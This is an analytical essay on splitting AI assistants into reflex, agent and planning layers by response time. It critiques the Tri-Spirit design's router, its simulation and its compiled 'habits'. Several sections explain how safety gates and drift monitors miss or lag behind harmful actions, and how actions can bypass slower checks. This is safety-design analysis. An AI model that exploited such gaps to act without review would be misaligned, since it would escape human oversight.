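# Splitting AI assistants into reflex, agent and planning layers by response time, and what the split costs in safety

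## Latency budgets and the three layers

Some AI assistants consist of layers that work at different speeds. A small controller reacts within milliseconds, a language model interprets requests and picks actions within about a second, and a larger or longer-thinking model makes plans over seconds or minutes. The design comes from mobile robotics, where it became standard in the 1990s. Engineers have revived it for agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The layers make an assistant faster, but they also let some actions take effect before the slowest and most thorough layer has assessed them, which may endanger people or keep them safe.

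### One assistant, three deadlines

A household assistant might run a garage door motor, answer spoken questions and plan the family's week. If the closing door meets a bicycle, the motor has to stop within perhaps 50 milliseconds (ms). Someone who asks whether the door is shut will wait about a second before the pause becomes awkward. The weekly plan can take ten minutes. The longest of these deadlines is 12,000 times the shortest. The figures are illustrative, but a spread of that order is realistic.

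No single layer can handle all three tasks at the response times assumed in *Rethinking AI Hardware* (Chen, 2026). The paper simulates a three-layer design called Tri-Spirit, with average response times of 1,920 ms for a large model in the cloud, 155 ms for a small language model on the device and 5.5 ms for fixed rules. The cloud model can plan the week, but it would answer the question almost a second late and stop the door almost two seconds late. The small model would answer in time, but it plans less well and would take three times too long to stop the door. The rules would stop the door with time to spare, but they cannot plan.

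### The latency budget

A latency budget is the longest time a component may take before its answer is too late to be useful. The deadline behind it comes from the world outside the computer: how fast the door closes, how long a person will wait or, for a car, how far it travels before it can stop. A chain of steps that run one after another meets a deadline *D* only if

$$t_{\text{sense}} + t_{\text{network}} + t_{\text{model}} + t_{\text{check}} + t_{\text{act}} \le D$$

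The terms are the times taken by sensing, the network, the model, any safety check and the action. Subtracting any four of them from *D* gives the budget for the fifth.

Suppose the door should start to open within 300 ms of a car turning into the drive. The camera takes 20 ms, the small model on the device takes Chen's 155 ms, the network adds no delay, and the motor takes 40 ms to start. That makes 215 ms and leaves 85 ms for checking that the car belongs to the family. A reasoning model that runs for one second brings the total to 1,215 ms, about four times the deadline. Shortening the other steps would not help, because one second alone is more than 300 ms. A second call to the same small model would also miss the deadline, at 370 ms in total, but a lookup in a fixed list of number plates takes 5.5 ms and fits. With a deadline this short, the check has to be faster than the model whose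 choice it checks, and faster checks are usually cruder.

Adding up average times makes the latency budget look looser than it is. The latency of Chen's small model has a standard deviation of 30 ms, so a run two standard deviations slower than average takes 215 ms and leaves only 25 ms for the check. Chen acknowledges that real systems have more very slow runs than a bell curve predicts, so a careful designer budgets for them.

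In this example the designer could also let the driver wait, since a door that opens late harms nobody, but a delay is not acceptable when the door is coming down on a child.

### The layers and their time ranges

The reflex layer uses fixed rules or a small controller to map a trigger to an action, and never calls a language model. The agent layer above it is a language model that interprets requests and chooses actions within about a second. The planning layer, a model that is larger or thinks for longer, sets goals and reviews hard cases. A router, which may be a rule or a model, decides which layer handles a task. Escalation means passing a task or a doubtful action up to a slower layer.

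The time ranges Chen proposes for language-model assistants are close to the cycle times that Bonasso, Firby and colleagues (1997) gave for a robot design called 3T in *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents*.

| Layer | 3T robots, 1997 | Tri-Spirit proposal, 2026 | Job in the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex | milliseconds | microseconds to milliseconds | stop the door |
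| Agent | tenths of a second | milliseconds to seconds | answer a question |
| Planning | seconds to tens of seconds | seconds to minutes | plan the week |

Computers became much faster between those two dates. Builders seem to have used the extra speed for heavier computation within each response-time range, which makes sense if physical surroundings and people set the deadlines, rather than computer speed.

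Bonasso and colleagues considered speed, data volume and the need for changes at run time when they assigned a task to a layer. They put obstacle avoidance in the bottom layer because it runs in a tight loop, but kept path planning out because it would have slowed down everything waiting for its answer. Tasks that use a lot of data, such as camera images, also went in the bottom layer, since the layers exchanged only short commands and signals. Routines that a human operator might want to change while the robot was running went higher up, because the fast skills in the bottom layer typically had to be compiled beforehand, which made that layer the hardest to correct during operation.

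### Where a check can stand

An inline check must finish before the action takes effect. Chen's safety gates are inline checks. The generic agent loop in Alenezi's *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) also checks inline, comparing each proposed step with policy before it calls any tool. An inline check uses part of the latency budget, and if the total time exceeds the deadline, the designer has to accept a late action, a weaker check or a check somewhere else.

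A concurrent check runs while the agent is working, so the agent may act before the check finishes. In the garage example, a one-second check that starts as soon as the camera has delivered its picture ends at 1,020 ms. The door starts moving at 215 ms, so it moves for 805 ms before the check ends. Running the two in parallel saves only the 195 ms that the model and motor needed anyway. The longer the agent takes to act, the more time this saves. A check that starts this early can judge the situation or the request, but not the action, which does not exist yet.

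A check that runs after an action can only correct or undo it, so the check's value depends on the action. The assistant can close a door it opened by mistake, but it can't take back a wrong answer that a listener has already heard.

A bypass is an action that takes effect without the deliberative check meant to cover it. Designers create some bypasses on purpose, for instance by exempting a class of urgent actions from review. Others come from error, as when a router sends a risky task to the reflex layer, or from timing, as when a concurrent check returns the correct result 805 ms late. A bypass is not necessarily harmful. If a language model normally reviews motor commands, stopping a motor without waiting for that review is also a bypass.

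### Robots that could not wait for their planners

Until the mid-1980s, most researchers built robot control as a single chain. Sensors fed a model of the world, a planner used the model to work out a sequence of actions, and an execution program carried them out. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, describes two problems with this design. Planning took so long that the world could change and invalidate the plan. And when a step turned out unexpectedly, the robot could carry on with steps that didn't suit the new situation, forcing a researcher to run after it and push the emergency stop.

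In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) replaced the chain with a stack of behaviours. Level 0 avoids contact with objects, level 1 wanders about, level 2 explores, and the levels continue up to reasoning about how objects behave. The builder debugs level 0 thoroughly and never alters it afterwards. Higher levels act by replacing the signals of lower ones. If a higher level is late, the lower ones keep running and the robot still behaves sensibly, if less cleverly. This is attractive for safety, but a higher level can also override collision avoidance by replacing its signals.

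The approach worked very well for moving around without collisions but then seemed to reach a limit. Its most ambitious product was Herbert, a robot for collecting soda cans, and Gat found no record of Herbert completing the whole task flawlessly. Around 1991, at least three groups, working more or less independently, arrived at a compromise with a fast reactive part, a slow planner and a middle part connecting the two. Gat traces the earliest description to James Firby's 1989 doctoral thesis and calls the reactive part the controller, the middle part the sequencer and the planner the deliberator.

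The controller links sensors directly to motors. Each cycle must finish within a short, fixed time, and the controller must detect its own failures so that the other layers can recover from them. The sequencer selects which behaviour the controller runs next. It keeps a record of what has happened but does not search through possible futures, because that would take too long. The deliberator does that search, and the robot may change behaviour several times before a result comes back. All three layers run at once. Bonasso and colleagues call this concurrency the key to making planning useful in a robot, though they also admit that they could request that a skill run at a certain frequency but could not enforce it.

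Alfred, a robot that Gat describes from a 1993 competition, shows what the bottom layer was for. A safety rule ran constantly, stopping the robot when an obstacle was close in front and slowing it when one was further away. A single detection was enough to slow it, but it could speed up again only after several clear readings in a row. This kept Alfred reliably slow in cluttered areas even when its sonar missed obstacles.

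In today's assistants, a language model has replaced the sequencer. The sequencer ran procedures that a programmer had written and could read through. A language model handles far more situations, but its behavior is much harder to predict. Alenezi connects the two traditions and argues that such hybrids are only as reliable as their interfaces, escalation rules and time budgets.

### Fast and slow thinking

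Designers also appeal to psychology. *Hierarchical Control*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook, supports its layers with Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1, which is fast, automatic and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow, deliberate and based on reasoning. Psychologists are much less comfortable with such "dual-process" theories than the engineers who borrow them.

A long-running criticism of dual-process theory is that the features assigned to each kind of thinking do not reliably occur together. *Dual Process Theory* (2022) notes that six either-or features allow 64 combinations, while the popular account allows only two. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) defend the theory but concede much of this criticism. They dropped the labels System 1 and System 2, and they treat speed as only a correlate. They define reflective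 thinking by its use of working memory and its ability to handle hypothetical situations. Fast answers can come from reflective thinking, and intuitive answers can be correct.

Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) argue in *The Insidious Number Two* that this retreat leaves too little, because a defining feature that correlates with nothing else yields no predictions. They also quote later papers in which the defenders still describe one kind of thinking as fast and the other as slow. The objection has some force, although Evans and Stanovich do claim imperfect correlations.

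*Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) finds no solid evidence that certain answers are available only to deliberation, as many dual-process accounts assume. In one meta-analysis it cites, experiments that limited deliberation or favoured intuition raised the share of cooperative choices by 3.1% on average, a small effect for a supposed change of system. The assumption also undermines the standard explanations of how people know when to stop and think. If only slow thinking can produce the second answer, it is hard to see how fast thinking could detect that one is needed. A router faces the same difficulty whenever it has to identify a hard task without first working through it.

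The dispute is still open. Türkoğlu and Demir (2026), in *Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology*, review models in which slow thinking intervenes on fast defaults, models in which both run in parallel and compete, and newer hybrids of the two. An assistant's layers are engineered, so their existence doesn't depend on which model is right. But the dispute does undermine two assumptions that often come with the metaphor, that the slow answer is the right one and that the system will request it when needed.

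### The argument for the split

Without the psychology, the case for dividing an assistant into layers rests on these premises:

1. The deadlines of its tasks differ so much that no single model can meet them all and do every task well.
2. Better decisions take longer.
3. A slow layer can supervise a fast one.

The first premise depends on how fast models currently are. Gat defines "fast" and "slow" relative to how quickly the environment changes. He grants that a fast enough planner could run inside the controller, which would make the layers unnecessary, but in 1998 no planner was close to fast enough for realistic environments. On Chen's assumed times, a small language model is still three times too slow for the garage door.

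The second premise seems safe for a weekly plan but much less safe for decisions about anything that moves. Extra thinking improves a decision only if the facts it started from are still true when the thinking ends. Türkoğlu and Demir also describe research in which people with little time and limited information made better decisions using simple rules of thumb than using analysis.

Safety depends mostly on the third premise, which I expect to fail first if "supervise" means "veto". A supervisor that needs a second to respond cannot veto an action due in 300 ms. It can set limits beforehand, block the next action or repair the damage. On Alfred, the slower layers chose where to go, and the fast layer had the veto, a rule of a few lines that stopped the robot when something was in the way.

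## Routing tasks between three layers: the Tri-Spirit proposal

Chen published Tri-Spirit, the three-layer design whose response times appear above, in April 2026. Its planning layer is a large commercial language model in the cloud. The agent layer is a smaller model that runs on the device and breaks requests into steps. This smaller model has 7 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The reflex layer runs finite-state machines, which are fixed tables that pair each situation and event with a response.

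The layers exchange messages over an asynchronous bus, so a layer keeps working while it waits for an answer. In Chen's sketch, the bus has a priority queue that lets urgent messages overtake routine ones. A message between layers on the same device takes less than a microsecond, while the time for a message to the cloud depends on the network. If the network fails, the reflex layer keeps running and the agent layer continues with the tasks it can handle.

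Chen also requires the time ranges of the three layers to stay far apart. In the simulation, a task sent to the cloud takes 2,146 ms on average, about as long as 14 decisions by the agent layer or 390 reactions by the reflex layer. This gap keeps the planner from changing the agent's instructions in the middle of every step, but the device may act more than a dozen times before the planner can intervene.

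### The routing rule

The router gives each task two scores between 0 and 1, *l* for urgency and *c* for complexity, and compares them with four thresholds. With Chen's default values the rule is

$$
R(l,c)=\begin{cases}
\text{reflex layer} & \text{if } l<0.25 \text{ and } c<0.30\\
\text{agent layer} & \text{otherwise, if } l<0.70 \text{ and } c<0.75\\
\text{planning layer} & \text{in all other cases}
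\end{cases}
$$

A task reaches a fast layer only if both scores are low enough, and one high score is enough to send it up.

The routing rule depends on whether a high or low urgency score means a task is urgent, and the paper is inconsistent about this. A high score means an urgent task in section 5.1, but a low score means a tight deadline in section 9.2.

Stopping a garage door within 50 ms is a very simple task, with *c* = 0.05. On the scale of section 5.1, its urgency might be 0.95. That is above both urgency thresholds, so the stop command goes to the cloud and takes effect about two seconds late. The reflex layer would get simple jobs that nobody is waiting for, such as deleting last month's camera footage. On the scale of section 9.2, stopping the door scores 0.05 and correctly goes to the reflex layer.

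So the rule works only on the second scale. The simulation evidently used that scale, because its reflex layer received the tasks with tight deadlines. The error is easy to correct, but a programmer who built the router from section 5.1 alone would send the most urgent tasks to the slowest layer. From here on, a low *l* means a tight deadline.

### Four requests

The scores in this table are illustrative. The last column shows where each task would go if the programmer used the scale in section 5.1, which turns *l* into 1 − *l*.

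| Task | *l* | *c* | Layer | Layer with the scale reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim a light | 0.10 | 0.05 | reflex | planning |
| Unlock the front door | 0.10 | 0.05 | reflex | planning |
| Plan a trip | 0.95 | 0.90 | planning | planning |
| Handle a carbon monoxide alarm | 0.05 | 0.90 | planning | planning |

The light and the trip go to suitable layers, but the alarm does not. If the alarm goes off at night and one resident doesn't respond, the assistant has to decide whether to shut down the boiler, whom to call and whether to open the door for an ambulance crew. This is about as urgent as a household task can be, but its complexity score of 0.90 rules out both faster layers, however urgent it is.

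With Chen's assumed times, the planner would answer in about two seconds, which might be acceptable. Planners that control real machines can take much longer. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (Astribot Team, 2026) timed a home-robot assistant called PHILIA. In 122 turns in which its language-model agent used a robot, the median time was 25 seconds and the 99th percentile was nearly five minutes. An assistant should probably split a boiler emergency so that the reflex layer shuts down the boiler at once while the planner works out the rest. Chen's rule assigns a whole task to one layer, so somebody would have to split the task before the router scores it.

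The rule also sends simple tasks to the cloud if they aren't urgent. Switching off the porch light some time before midnight might score *l* = 0.90 and *c* = 0.05, so it would go to the planner. This is harmless but wasteful, and the light stays on if the network is down.

### The missing stakes variable

Unlocking the front door has the same two scores as dimming the light, and the router has no other input, so both tasks go to the reflex layer. Dimming the light by mistake annoys the household for a few seconds, but a wrongly unlocked door may let in a burglar, and relocking it would not undo that. Chen's design includes separate safety gates that can block an action after routing, but the router sets how much processing an action gets without any measure of the harm it could do.

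Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, argue that a router is "also a safety policy", because it decides which requests get competent handling, evidence and human oversight. They want it to consider the consequences of an error as well as its probability. Their expected cost per request is

$$C = C_{\text{infer}} + C_{\text{retry}} + C_{\text{review}} + \sum_k p_k L_k$$

The first three terms are the costs of running the model, retrying and human review. In the sum, *p* is the probability of each kind of failure and *L* is the damage it does.

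Suppose two reflex rules handle equally fast and complex tasks, and each misfires once in 10,000 requests. A check costing one cent per request reduces this to once in 100,000. If a misfire only dims the wrong light, the check costs far more than it saves. If a misfire opens the front door and leads to a $5,000 loss, the check lowers the expected loss from 50 cents to 5 cents per request, so it is worth using.

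Some harms can't defensibly be weighed against savings in time or money, so Abbas and colleagues cap the probability of failures that cause them. This seems right for a front door. Their limit on response time is less convincing because it applies to the average, which a system can meet even if the door stops two seconds late one time in a thousand. They also support the framework with arguments about five kinds of deployment rather than with experiments.

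A second proposal is closer to Chen's setting because it routes each step of an agent's work separately. *Agentic Routing* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) describes a router that accounts for the remaining risk of "irreversible or weakly recoverable actions", but its mathematics has no separate term for this risk. The router minimises expected task failure plus cost, minus a reward for immediate success, so the risk of an irreversible mistake must be reflected in those quantities. Since the router learns from logs of earlier runs, it can learn how harmful a wrongly opened door is only if the logs contain such mistakes and record them as failures.

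Home products use a much simpler method. Google's *Secondary User Verification*, a guide for makers of devices that work with its voice assistant, distinguishes three levels of challenge: none, a spoken yes or no, and a PIN. In Google's example, turning on the lights requires no challenge, arming an alarm requires a yes, and disarming it requires a PIN. In *Integrating with Google Home*, instructions from the lock maker August, the assistant likewise asks for a PIN before it unlocks the front door. The stakes depend on the type of device and the action requested, so the software can look them up in a table without calling a model. That lookup would fit even within the reflex layer's time limit, although the user needs several seconds to give the PIN.

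Adding such a table to Tri-Spirit would solve the front-door problem, but a rule that sent every high-stakes task to a slower layer would create a new one, because stopping the garage door above a child is also high-stakes and has to stay in the reflex layer. The router has to account for both the harm if an action is wrong and the harm if it is late. For the front door, a wrong action is much more harmful than a late one, and the reverse is true for the garage door.

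### The simulation

Chen simulated 2,000 synthetic tasks. The router sent 45.6% of them to the reflex layer, 22.1% to the agent layer and 22.4% to the planner. Another 10.0% ran as compiled habits, which are repeated decisions that the system has turned into fixed routines. The average task took 523 ms, 75.6% less than the 2,146 ms it took when every task went to the cloud. Energy per task fell by 71.1%, from 46.1 to 13.3 millijoules, and 77.6% of the tasks could finish without a network connection.

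These results follow almost entirely from the inputs. Multiplying each layer's share by its average time, and counting habits as reflexes, gives

$$0.224 \times 2{,}146 + 0.221 \times 155 + 0.556 \times 5.5 \approx 518 \text{ ms}$$

which is within 1% of the simulated average. The planner accounts for 481 of those milliseconds. The offline figure is simply the share of tasks that did not go to the cloud. And the shares depend on the mix of tasks that Chen chose: if the scores covered both scales evenly, the default thresholds would give the reflex layer 7.5% of the tasks and the planner 47.5%, and the average would be about twice as high.

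The 95th percentile of response time, which one task in twenty exceeds, was only 8% lower than in the all-cloud system, because more than a fifth of the tasks still went to the cloud and took as long as before. It fell slightly because the slowest 5% of all tasks were now the slowest 22% of cloud tasks, rather than the slowest 5%. Someone who mostly asks hard questions would notice little benefit from the three layers.

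### Random routing gives the same average

Chen ran an ablation, a series of simulations that each remove or change one part of the design, to find out which parts produced the gain.

| Variant | Mean latency | Energy per task | Tasks possible offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the cloud | 2,146 ms | 46.1 mJ | 0% |
| Everything on the device's small model | 179 ms | 11.8 mJ | 100% |
| Tri-Spirit without the cloud planner | 93 ms | 6.2 mJ | 100% |
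| Tri-Spirit without the reflex layer | 601 ms | 18.4 mJ | 77.6% |
| Tri-Spirit without habits | 533 ms | 13.9 mJ | 77.6% |
| Tri-Spirit with random routing | 523 ms | 13.2 mJ | 77.6% |
| Full Tri-Spirit | 523 ms | 13.3 mJ | 77.6% |

The random router sent each layer the same share of tasks as the full system did, but without regard to what the tasks were. Its average latency differed from the full system's by 0.3 ms. Chen concludes that latency depends on how many tasks go to each layer, and that the routing rule is useful because it matches tasks to layers that can do them well.

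That conclusion is correct, and it shows a serious weakness in the measure. Under random routing, a command to stop the garage door has a 22.4% chance of going to the cloud and a 22.1% chance of going to the small model. Both would miss the 50 ms deadline, so the door would stop too late in 44.5% of cases. Yet the average latency is the same as with a router that sends every stop command to the right layer. The share of tasks that meet their own deadlines would be a more useful measure.

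Chen attributes 95.7% of the latency gain to local execution, 3.6% to the reflex layer and 0.5% to habits. The 95.7% comes from the variant without a planner, which saves 2,053 of the cloud's 2,146 ms. The full system saves only 1,623 ms because it still uses the cloud for hard tasks. Chen notes that the savings from each part can't simply be added together, and acknowledges that any system that ran most of its tasks on the device would get most of the advantage.

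The figures in the table count against the planner. Adding it to the local layers raises the average latency from 93 to 523 ms, doubles the energy use and makes more than a fifth of the tasks dependent on a network. Even the small model on its own is faster than the full design and uses less energy. The only reason to include the planner is that it does hard tasks better, but the simulation did not measure how well any layer did any task. Chen expects that random routing would lower the quality of about 22% of complex tasks, which is plausible, but the simulation did not test this.

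### Slower models on real devices

The simulation assumes a speed for each layer, and real devices look much slower. Guégain and Coignion (2026), in *The Battery Price of edge AI*, ran models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on two phones. The first token, a word or part of a word, appeared after 0.24 to 1.13 seconds on an iPhone 14 and after 0.48 to 1.41 seconds on a Pixel 8. These models are well below the size Chen proposes, yet they took longer to start an answer than the 155 ms Chen allows on average for the agent layer.

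Models of the proposed size did worse on a newer phone. In *Sustainability Is Not Linear*, Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues (2026) had models summarise a short text in at most 100 tokens on a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, and those with 8 and 9 billion parameters took well over ten seconds. The tests used only the phone's general-purpose processor, and a specialised chip could be considerably faster. A short command also needs fewer tokens than a summary. Still, an agent layer that takes several seconds would overlap with the planner's time range, breaking Chen's rule that the ranges stay far apart.

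The energy figures are even further off. Each run of the 9-billion-parameter model used more than 300 joules, about 25,000 times the 11.8 mJ that Chen's small model uses per task. Shorter answers cannot explain the difference, because even if the phone produced all 100 tokens, each token used at least 3 joules, about 250 times Chen's figure for an entire task.

Moving a model onto a phone does not necessarily save energy. Guégain and Coignion found that the phones they tested used about three times as much energy per token as a server running the same model on many requests at once. Tri-Spirit might still save energy by replacing a large model with a small one or with fixed rules, but the 71% reduction should not count as evidence of that.

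Measurement supports the assumed speed of only the fastest layer. The Astribot Team measured a response time of 1 ms for PHILIA's fixed rules, although from just five runs.

### Errors the simulation leaves out

Chen's simulation gives the router the urgency and complexity of every task in advance. A real router would have to estimate both, and Chen acknowledges that the simulation leaves out the resulting errors. Estimating would also take time, which would come out of the latency budget of the chosen layer. If routing took half a second, for example, a reflex layer that responds in 5.5 ms would be of little use.

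PHILIA gives an idea of the response times involved. It first tries fixed patterns, which takes 1 ms. If these don't settle the request, a local model with 4 billion parameters judges whether it concerns the robot. That takes 414 ms, which is longer than the 300 ms deadline for opening the garage door. The hardest requests go to a large cloud model that selects the skill and the robot, which adds another 3.6 seconds before the robot starts to act.

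In a test with 483 utterances, the local model was good at the yes-or-no question but poor at the full routing task. It treated 19% of the requests that had nothing to do with a robot as robot commands, and when the speaker named a particular robot, it picked the right one only 28% of the time. The slower, more expensive cloud model rejected every request that was not meant for a robot. It chose the right skill for 92% of the robot requests, but when the speaker named a robot, it picked the right one 83% of the time, so it would still sometimes have sent a command to the wrong machine.

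Judging difficulty seems to be harder still. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial routers in 14 settings. These routers choose a model for each query to save money rather than meet deadlines, but like Chen's router they have to assess a task before work on it begins. None beat a router that chose at random between two good models at the same average cost, and some were worse by more than 10 percentage points. The correlation between the difficulty of a query and the ability of the chosen model never rose above 0.20, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), a comparison of 33 models on 21 datasets, had already found that several recent routers, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

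Part of the cause lies in what developers reward. In the model that Wang and colleagues use, the gain from sending a query of difficulty *d* to a stronger model is

$$\sigma(\theta_1 - d) - \sigma(\theta_2 - d)$$

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the abilities of the strong and the weak model, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the difference into a probability of success. With abilities of 2 and 0, the gain is 46 percentage points at difficulty 1 but only 10 at difficulty 4, where both models usually fail. A router built to get the most correct answers for its budget will therefore escalate moderately hard queries and leave many of the hardest to the weak model. That may be sensible for a quiz. For an assistant that can open doors it is a bad policy, since a stronger model that cannot solve a problem may at least realise that it should ask someone.

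Many of the commercial routers relied mostly on the type of query, sending nearly all questions of one type to the same model. Query type is a poor guide to difficulty, which varies within every type, but a much better guide to stakes, because unlocking a front door is risky however simple the request. Google's challenges work on this basis.

Chen's averages would not reveal such errors and could make some look like improvements. If the router wrongly sent 5% of the planner's tasks to the reflex layer, the mean latency would fall by about 24 ms. If it wrongly sent 5% of the reflex tasks to the cloud, the mean would rise by about 49 ms, but it would not show whether the delayed tasks involved lights or closing doors.

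Chen did not test safety either. The paper sets out explicit safety constraints, but the simulation does not measure their miss rate or false-alarm rate. A test would have to include dangerous or hard-to-undo actions and realistic routing errors, and count how many of those actions took effect before a check finished.

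## Compiling repeated tasks into reflexes: Tri-Spirit's habits and safety gates

When Tri-Spirit's agent layer has handled the same kind of task several times, the system can compile it into a habit and move it to the reflex layer. In Chen's simulation, a habit takes 2.1 ms on average, against 155 ms for the small model on the device. No model evaluates the situation while the habit runs, so safety depends on earlier checks and on whether, as Chen argues, a habit is as safe as the decisions behind it. Paying a monthly electricity bill is a hard test of that argument, because money sent to the wrong account may never come back.

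### From repeated decisions to a fixed routine

The agent layer keeps a log of recent tasks and scores each kind of task for how habitual it has become. When the score passes a threshold, a compiler aligns the most recent traces, records of what the agent did in each run, and abstracts them into a template. The template for the bill might be to open the latest invoice, read the amount, send that amount to account 4471, and file the receipt. The amount becomes a slot that each run fills in because it varied from month to month, but the account number was always the same, so it could easily become fixed in the routine.

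The compiler then turns the template into a state machine or lookup table of the form

$$(\text{state}, x) \mapsto (\text{action}, \text{next state})$$

where *x* is a list of numbers describing the context. The finished habit moves to the reflex layer, and the agent layer monitors it. If the contexts of recent runs drift too far from the earlier ones, the agent layer withdraws the habit, and the language model handles the task again until the compiler has made a new one.

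Chen compares this to just-in-time compilation, in which a program runs slowly at first while the system records its most common paths, then switches to fast code made for those paths. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the same analogy in *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?*, but include the guards that Chen leaves out. Just-in-time compilers put these guards in the fast code to check during each run whether its assumptions still hold, and to return control to the slow version if they don't. Chen's drift monitor compares groups of runs, so it cannot check each run as a guard does.

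### The habit score

With Chen's default weights, the score is

$$S = 0.4f + 0.3r + 0.3s$$

and a task becomes a habit when *S* exceeds 0.75. The frequency *f* measures how often the task occurs. The regularity *r* is 1 minus the standard deviation of the gaps between runs divided by their mean, so it is close to 1 for a task that runs like clockwork and about 0 for one that occurs at random moments. The similarity *s* measures how alike the contexts of the runs are.

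Chen rescales all three inputs but does not specify the functions. One suggestion is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, but its standard form never exceeds about 0.73 for inputs up to 1, so no task could reach the threshold. The example below uses *r* and *s* unscaled and sets *f* = *n*/(*n* + 6), where *n* is the number of runs in the log.

| Task | *n* | *f* | *r* | *s* | Score | Habit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
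| Pay the bill, after four months | 4 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.74 | no |
| Pay the bill, after five months | 5 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.76 | yes |
| Dim the hall light at random times | 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.69 | no |

Tri-Spirit turns paying the bill into a habit after the fifth payment, but it never does the same for dimming the light, even though the household has dimmed it thousands of times and a mistake would be harmless.

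The score doesn't account for whether the earlier runs went well, so five overpayments produce the same 0.76 as five correct payments. Like the routing rule, it also leaves out how much harm a mistake could do. Regular timing counts in favour of compilation, and much of what a household does on a strict schedule is paying rent, insurance, loan instalments and the like.

### The three gates

A policy that comes from one of the model layers must pass three gates before the reflex layer may run it:

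$$\text{Conf}(\pi) > \theta_c \qquad \text{Risk}(\pi) < \theta_r \qquad \text{Verify}(\pi) = 1$$

Conf is a confidence figure that the model generates as part of its output. It can be lower when an invoice is illegible, but it can't account for a fact missing from the model's information, such as the supplier's change of banks last week. A habit also runs without a model, so any confidence figure available at run time dates from when the compiler created the habit.

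A small classifier rates the risk of an action by comparing its parameters with a table of rules. It can stop a $600 payment if the table caps payments at $200, or a payment to a new account if the table lists the known ones. The rules cover only the cases somebody thought of, so a $120 payment for a $60 bill would pass under the same cap.

Verify is a deterministic check that tests fixed conditions. It can confirm that the account number has the right format or that the routine files a receipt after paying. But it covers only the conditions its author wrote down, so it can pass a correctly formatted number that belongs to the wrong person.

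The system either sends a policy that fails a gate to the planning layer for review or rejects it with an error code. Chen does not make clear whether a habit passes the gates once, before deployment, or again at every run. This matters for the bill because only a check at run time can examine this month's amount. The rule table and the deterministic check need no language model and could probably run every time. But Chen's safety argument relies on the gates that the source traces passed, which suggests that a habit runs mostly on the approvals given to those earlier traces.

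### Does a habit inherit the safety of its traces?

Chen argues that a habit "inherits the safety properties of its source traces" within the range of contexts that the system monitors, because the compiler derives the habit from traces that passed the gates and drift triggers recompilation. Chen calls this a "correctness guarantee", but it holds only if the traces were safe, the template preserves what made them safe, the context *x* includes everything that matters, and the monitor detects changes in time.

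Passing the gates does not make a trace safe. If the supplier put the household on the wrong tariff in January, the agent may have overpaid five times without breaking any rule, and the habit will keep overpaying. *Auto* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) reports the same effect with a compiler that turns an agent's recorded behaviour into small programs. In a test on support tickets, the compiled programs agreed with the original agent on 96.9% of the inputs it had already handled. Yet 53.8% of all compiled answers differed from the test designers' intended labels, because the compiler had copied the agent's three categories and the designers had six.

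Abstracting traces into a template can remove the check that made them safe. When a language model paid the bill, it read the invoice every month and could have caught new bank details or a $60 bill that had become $600. Nothing like that happened in the five recorded months, so neither the traces nor the template has a step for handling it. The habit repeats the payments without having the model read the invoice. If the supplier changes banks, the habit pays the old account, and if a faulty meter produces a $600 invoice, the habit pays $600 unless a rule stops it.

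Ni and colleagues found a milder form of this in their own system, SkillCache. Three of its compiled routines contained fixed values that should have come from the request. The routines passed a full replay of the original task, where those values were correct, but gave wrong answers when the request changed. *TraceCompiler*, by El Yadouni and Li (2026), is stricter and accepts a dependency between two steps only if a value in the later step must have come from the earlier one. The system refused to compile a routine for updating a music playlist because the recordings did not show whether the agent had added or removed songs.

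The context vector *x* is the weakest part of Chen's argument. Chen's examples of its contents are the time of day, the state of the device and a profile of the user. None of these changes when the supplier's account or the payment amount changes, so the drift monitor would not detect either change, however many wrong payments the habit made.

A designer could add the payee and the amount to *x*, but the result would still depend on how the system measures similarity, and a forged invoice resembles a real one. Jaber and Jaber fed their system 300 support tickets, introducing new categories along the way. A guard compared the wording of each ticket with earlier ones and was supposed to send unfamiliar tickets back to a language model. With a loose setting, compiled programs answered 272 tickets, and 48.9% of those answers disagreed with the intended labels. A stricter setting reduced this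 to 28.4% but made the run about four times as expensive. In another run, tickets about fraud resembled earlier ones about billing so closely that the guard let most of them through, and the system never collected enough new examples to recompile.

Even a monitor with the right inputs reacts only after money has moved, because it compares runs that have already taken place. Chen measures drift with the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic for how much two sets of observations differ. A standard way to choose its threshold is to ask how often a random division of all the runs would look as different as the real division into old and new. With five old payments and one new one, there are only six ways to pick the odd one out, so even a complete change could be chance with a probability of one in six. With *k* new payments, the smallest possible probability is

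$$p_{\min} = 1 \Big/ \binom{5+k}{k}$$

which gives 4.8% for two payments and 0.8% for four. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 5% therefore needs at least two wrong payments, and one with a rate of 1% needs four, or four months. A looser threshold would react sooner but would also withdraw more habits that work.

### Systems that cache or replay plans

Several systems reuse an agent's earlier work, but they differ in how much they still leave to a model. *Agentic Plan Caching* (Zhang, Wornow and colleagues, 2025) keeps a model involved throughout. After a successful run, the system removes names and numbers from the plan and stores it under a keyword such as "working capital ratio". When a later question yields the same keyword, a small model adapts the stored plan, so a large model isn't needed to write a new one.

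SkillCache compiles the mechanical steps of one completed run into programs and uses the model for steps that need judgment. In *Making Agents More Consistent* (Weber and Taneja, 2026), a small model only selects a prepared database query and fills in its values. Jaber and Jaber's compiled programs don't call a model.

| System | Tasks | Saving | Check during reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | financial, mathematical and research questions | 50% of cost, 27% of time | a model adapts the plan and reviews each result |
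| Ni and colleagues | 87 tasks in office work, software, science and other fields | 74–81% of tokens, 69–72% of time | a step that ends in an error goes back to the model |
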